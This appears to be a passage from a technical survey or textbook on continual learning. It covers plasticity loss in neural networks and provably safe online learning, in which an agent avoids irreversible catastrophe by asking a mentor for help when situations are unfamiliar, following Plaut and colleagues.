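In a last layer of 512 units, the method replaced only about one unit every 200 updates. It had the best results on the ImageNet tasks and eliminated the deficit in the 100-class experiment. With a little weight decay, it also kept the robot walking.

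Later comparisons give less support to any single remedy. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) had networks memorise new random labels for the same images in each task. Weight decay kept an 18-layer network almost perfect on two sets of images, but it failed on one of the language tasks and with a four-layer network on handwritten digits. Shrink and Perturb worked well on language but was erratic on images. Resetting dormant units helped somewhat with images and much less with language.

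Liu and Mou also showed that the speed of change matters. When the labels changed all at once, the unprotected four-layer network fell from perfect accuracy to random guessing within 50 tasks. When each change was spread over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed close to perfect for most of the run. Their explanation is that training can follow a small change because the best settings move only slightly, whereas a sudden change can leave the network stuck at a poor solution. Tests with sudden changes may therefore exaggerate the problem for a system whose environment drifts slowly.

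However, a system can lose some of its ability to learn even when its data drifts slowly or not at all. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After every full round, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned. Larger models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse. The three smallest models also declined when all eight languages were mixed from the start, so that the task never changed.

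The decline began later in larger models. For a model with $P$ parameters, the fitted number of 5-billion-token blocks before it begins is

$$1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.83}$$

Doubling a model's size therefore postpones the decline by a factor of about 1.8. With the exact exponent, the formula predicts that the decline begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters. That is 90 times as much text as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for, so a model trained once by that rule should stay well below the limit, but a model that its developers keep updating for years could reach it. The formula is extrapolated from much smaller models, although it roughly agrees with an earlier finding that billion-parameter models became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens.

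Nobody has found a single cause for the decline in learning. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured the size of the weights, the share of dormant units and the behaviour of the attention heads (the parts of a language model that combine information from different tokens). None of these consistently tracked the decline. For example, in a model with 12 million parameters, the share of dormant units stopped rising while learning kept getting worse.

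Because the cause is unknown, researchers have tried many approaches. *NeuMoSync* (2026) sorts them into resets, limits on the weights and changes to the network's architecture. Resets can disrupt a system in use. *AltNet* (2025) notes that resetting a whole network causes a sharp drop in performance, and *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) criticises many partial resets for destroying what the network has learned. That paper instead proposes shifting neurons' inputs to keep them from becoming inactive.

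*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that linear networks keep their plasticity however many layers they have. But they can represent only linear rules, so their approximation error is often large. A designer may have to choose between a class of models with a low error floor and one that can keep learning.

### One chance in a million

Now suppose some mistakes cannot be undone. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the formula for error-free runs gives about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster over a million decisions. To keep that chance to 1 percent, the risk per decision must be about one in 100 million.

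Even a risk that shrinks towards zero may not be low enough. Suppose that it is $1/t$ at step $t$, starting from step 2. The chance of surviving $T$ steps is then

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \dots \times \frac{T-1}{T} = \frac{1}{T}$$

which is one in a million after a million steps. If the risk shrinks like $1/t^2$ instead, the chance of survival never falls below one half. A vanishing error rate is a success for the rain forecaster, but a system that can't afford one disaster needs the sum of all its risks to stay small.

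Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build this requirement into the objective. At each step the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The payoffs multiply to give the chance of surviving the whole run, so the agent's regret is

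$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. This is the extra risk of catastrophe from using the agent instead of the mentor. Plaut and colleagues want this total to approach zero for longer horizons, together with the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

The agent never sees the payoffs, just as in real life we can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It can't safely test an action either, since the test could cause a disaster. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor, and it needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the mentor's action is right for one input, using it for another adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

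### Why asking occasionally is not enough in general

This assumption alone does not make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor shrinks toward zero, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1. Even when the mentor is perfectly safe, such an agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof uses inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1 and cuts this range into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, while the other is safe at the edges but becomes more dangerous towards the middle. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so a question about one section gives no information about the others.

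Suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 questions and 20,000 sections, with $L = 1$. At least 95 percent of the sections never get a question, so the agent can only guess in them. On average, a wrong guess has a one in 80,000 chance of causing a disaster. But the agent makes about 475,000 wrong guesses, so the expected number of disasters would be about six if the run could continue after each one, and the agent's chance of surviving the run is about 0.3 percent.

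This works only if the number of sections is neither too large nor too small. With a million sections, each would be so narrow that even a wrong action would carry almost no risk. With 1,000, the agent could ask about every one. If the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, there is always a number in between for which the agent fails.

### An agent that asks when a situation is unfamiliar

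The safe actions in that proof follow no pattern that an agent could learn. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online sense. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension, and in the second case the inputs must not be too concentrated on any small set.

Their algorithm gives a weight to each policy in a finite set that closely approximates the class, much as the rain forecaster gave weights to advisers. At each step it does the following:

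1. With a small probability, ask the mentor regardless of the input, and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, pick a policy at random in proportion to weight and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the most similar recorded input for which the mentor chose that action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor, follow the answer and add it to the record.
4. If it is close enough, take the proposed action.

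Suppose an agent controls a relief valve, and the mentor opens the valve whenever the pressure is above some level. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mentor has kept it closed at 0.60 and opened it at 0.62. The agent asks the mentor if the nearest example of the proposed action is more than 0.01 away. If the chosen policy proposes "closed" at 0.595, the agent goes ahead, because the example at 0.60 is only 0.005 away. If the policy proposes "open" at 0.605, the agent asks, because the nearest example of opening the valve is 0.015 away.

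The weights limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the check for unfamiliar inputs limits the risk each time it does. When a single number describes the input, as here, a run of a million steps has about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1 percent. In a run of a trillion steps, the number of mistakes rises to about 10,000, but each adds a risk of only about 1 in 100 million, so the total falls to about 0.01 percent.

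This is possible because the algorithm's settings depend on the planned length of the run, so an agent with a longer run uses a stricter test of familiarity from the first day. The result doesn't mean that the risk already taken fades as the agent continues.

The guarantee weakens quickly if describing a situation takes more than one number. With $n$ numbers, the total added risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of steps with a question shrinks like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The table shows only these powers and leaves out constants and logarithms, which could make the real bounds much worse.

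| Numbers that describe a situation | Steps | Added risk | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 trillion | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3 | 1 million | 14% | 37% |
| 3 | 1 trillion | 1.9% | 14% |
| 10 | 1 million | 52% | 72% |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 27% | 52% |

With ten numbers, it would take about $10^{42}$ steps for the share of questions to fall to 10 percent.

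### What the guarantee assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the problem is realizable, meaning that the mentor's policy lies in a known, learnable class. The policy of an engineer who opens a valve above a fixed pressure may lie in such a class. The policy of a doctor who weighs test results, a patient's manner and the memory of a similar case probably does not, and nobody could write down a class certain to contain it.

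Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor on 1 percent of inputs. In the one-number example, an agent that learns this policy makes about 10,000 mistakes in a million steps instead of 100. If each mistake carries a risk of up to 0.0001, the bound on the total risk is 1, which guarantees nothing. The bound gets worse in longer runs, because the number of mistakes now grows faster than the risk of each one shrinks.

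A stricter test of familiarity can't make the argument work. The permitted distance would have to shrink faster than $1/T$ to bring the total risk towards zero. Covering the range from 0 to 1 with examples that close together takes more than $T$ questions, so the agent might have to ask at every step. An approximation error of 1 percent leaves the rain forecaster with a constant error, but here it can remove the guarantee entirely.

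Widening the class until it includes the mentor's policy can increase the number of policies the algorithm has to track. If each input is a single number and the system runs for a million steps, a class of VC dimension $d$ can require tracking up to $410{,}000^d$ policies. The limit is 410,000 for a single cut, where $d = 1$, and about $10^{56}$ for $d = 10$.

The agent also needs local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues show that without it, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, in which case even a learnable class is not enough. The assumption is reasonable for pressure readings, but less so for computer commands, where one wrong character can delete a database. The agent must also measure similarity correctly. Its safety is limited by how well it recognises what it doesn't know, as with a language model that should say "I don't know".

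The mentor must follow one fixed policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a mentor who learns or whose judgement changes over time. The mentor also has to be safe, because the guarantee covers only the risk that the agent adds. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each step, a perfect imitator still has a 63 percent chance of disaster over a million steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

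### When an action closes off the future

People want an agent to do its job as well as avoid disaster. A self-driving car that never leaves the garage is safe, but it can't take anyone where they need to go. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards, in a world where some actions permanently change what is possible later.

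A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. The agent starts with a choice between two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent without help can't guarantee a good result, because it can learn the answer only by choosing.

Many theories avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or that someone regularly resets it. Others judge the agent only on the situations it gets into. By that standard, an agent in Hell accumulates no further regret, since every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare two runs from the same start, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every step.

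The proof builds the agent in stages, starting with an ordinary online learner that gets feedback at every step. It first converts this into a learner that gets feedback only from occasional random questions. Adding the test for unfamiliar situations then gives an agent that avoids catastrophe. The last stage shows, without changing the algorithm, that such an agent must also get nearly as much reward as the mentor.

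That last stage treats a lasting departure from the mentor's path as a kind of catastrophe. If situations have one dimension, the total risk of this over a million steps is about 3 percent, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A departure can lose at most the rewards of the whole run, so with rewards of up to 1 per step, the expected loss is about 30,000 out of a million. In general, the regret over $T$ steps in $n$ dimensions is of the order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the average loss per step approaches zero although the total can keep growing. This is a weaker guarantee than the one about catastrophe, where the total itself approaches zero.

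The number of questions grows at the same rate as the regret, so both have the same problem as before. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the formula gives a loss of about 53 percent of the possible reward. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, because its rates are slow and it needs a perfect measure of similarity, a known policy class and a complete view of the current situation. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably, because the agent would not have to learn everything by asking.

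The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent will ever do better than its mentor. In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy proved a result that does ensure this, for a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But her method needs a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the world, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many situations, so the same one may never occur twice.

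Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents without a mentor could learn from harm that stops short of disaster, as people become more careful with food after a bad case of food poisoning. Their theory doesn't yet cover this kind of learning, which would work only for dangers that cause survivable harm before they cause a disaster.
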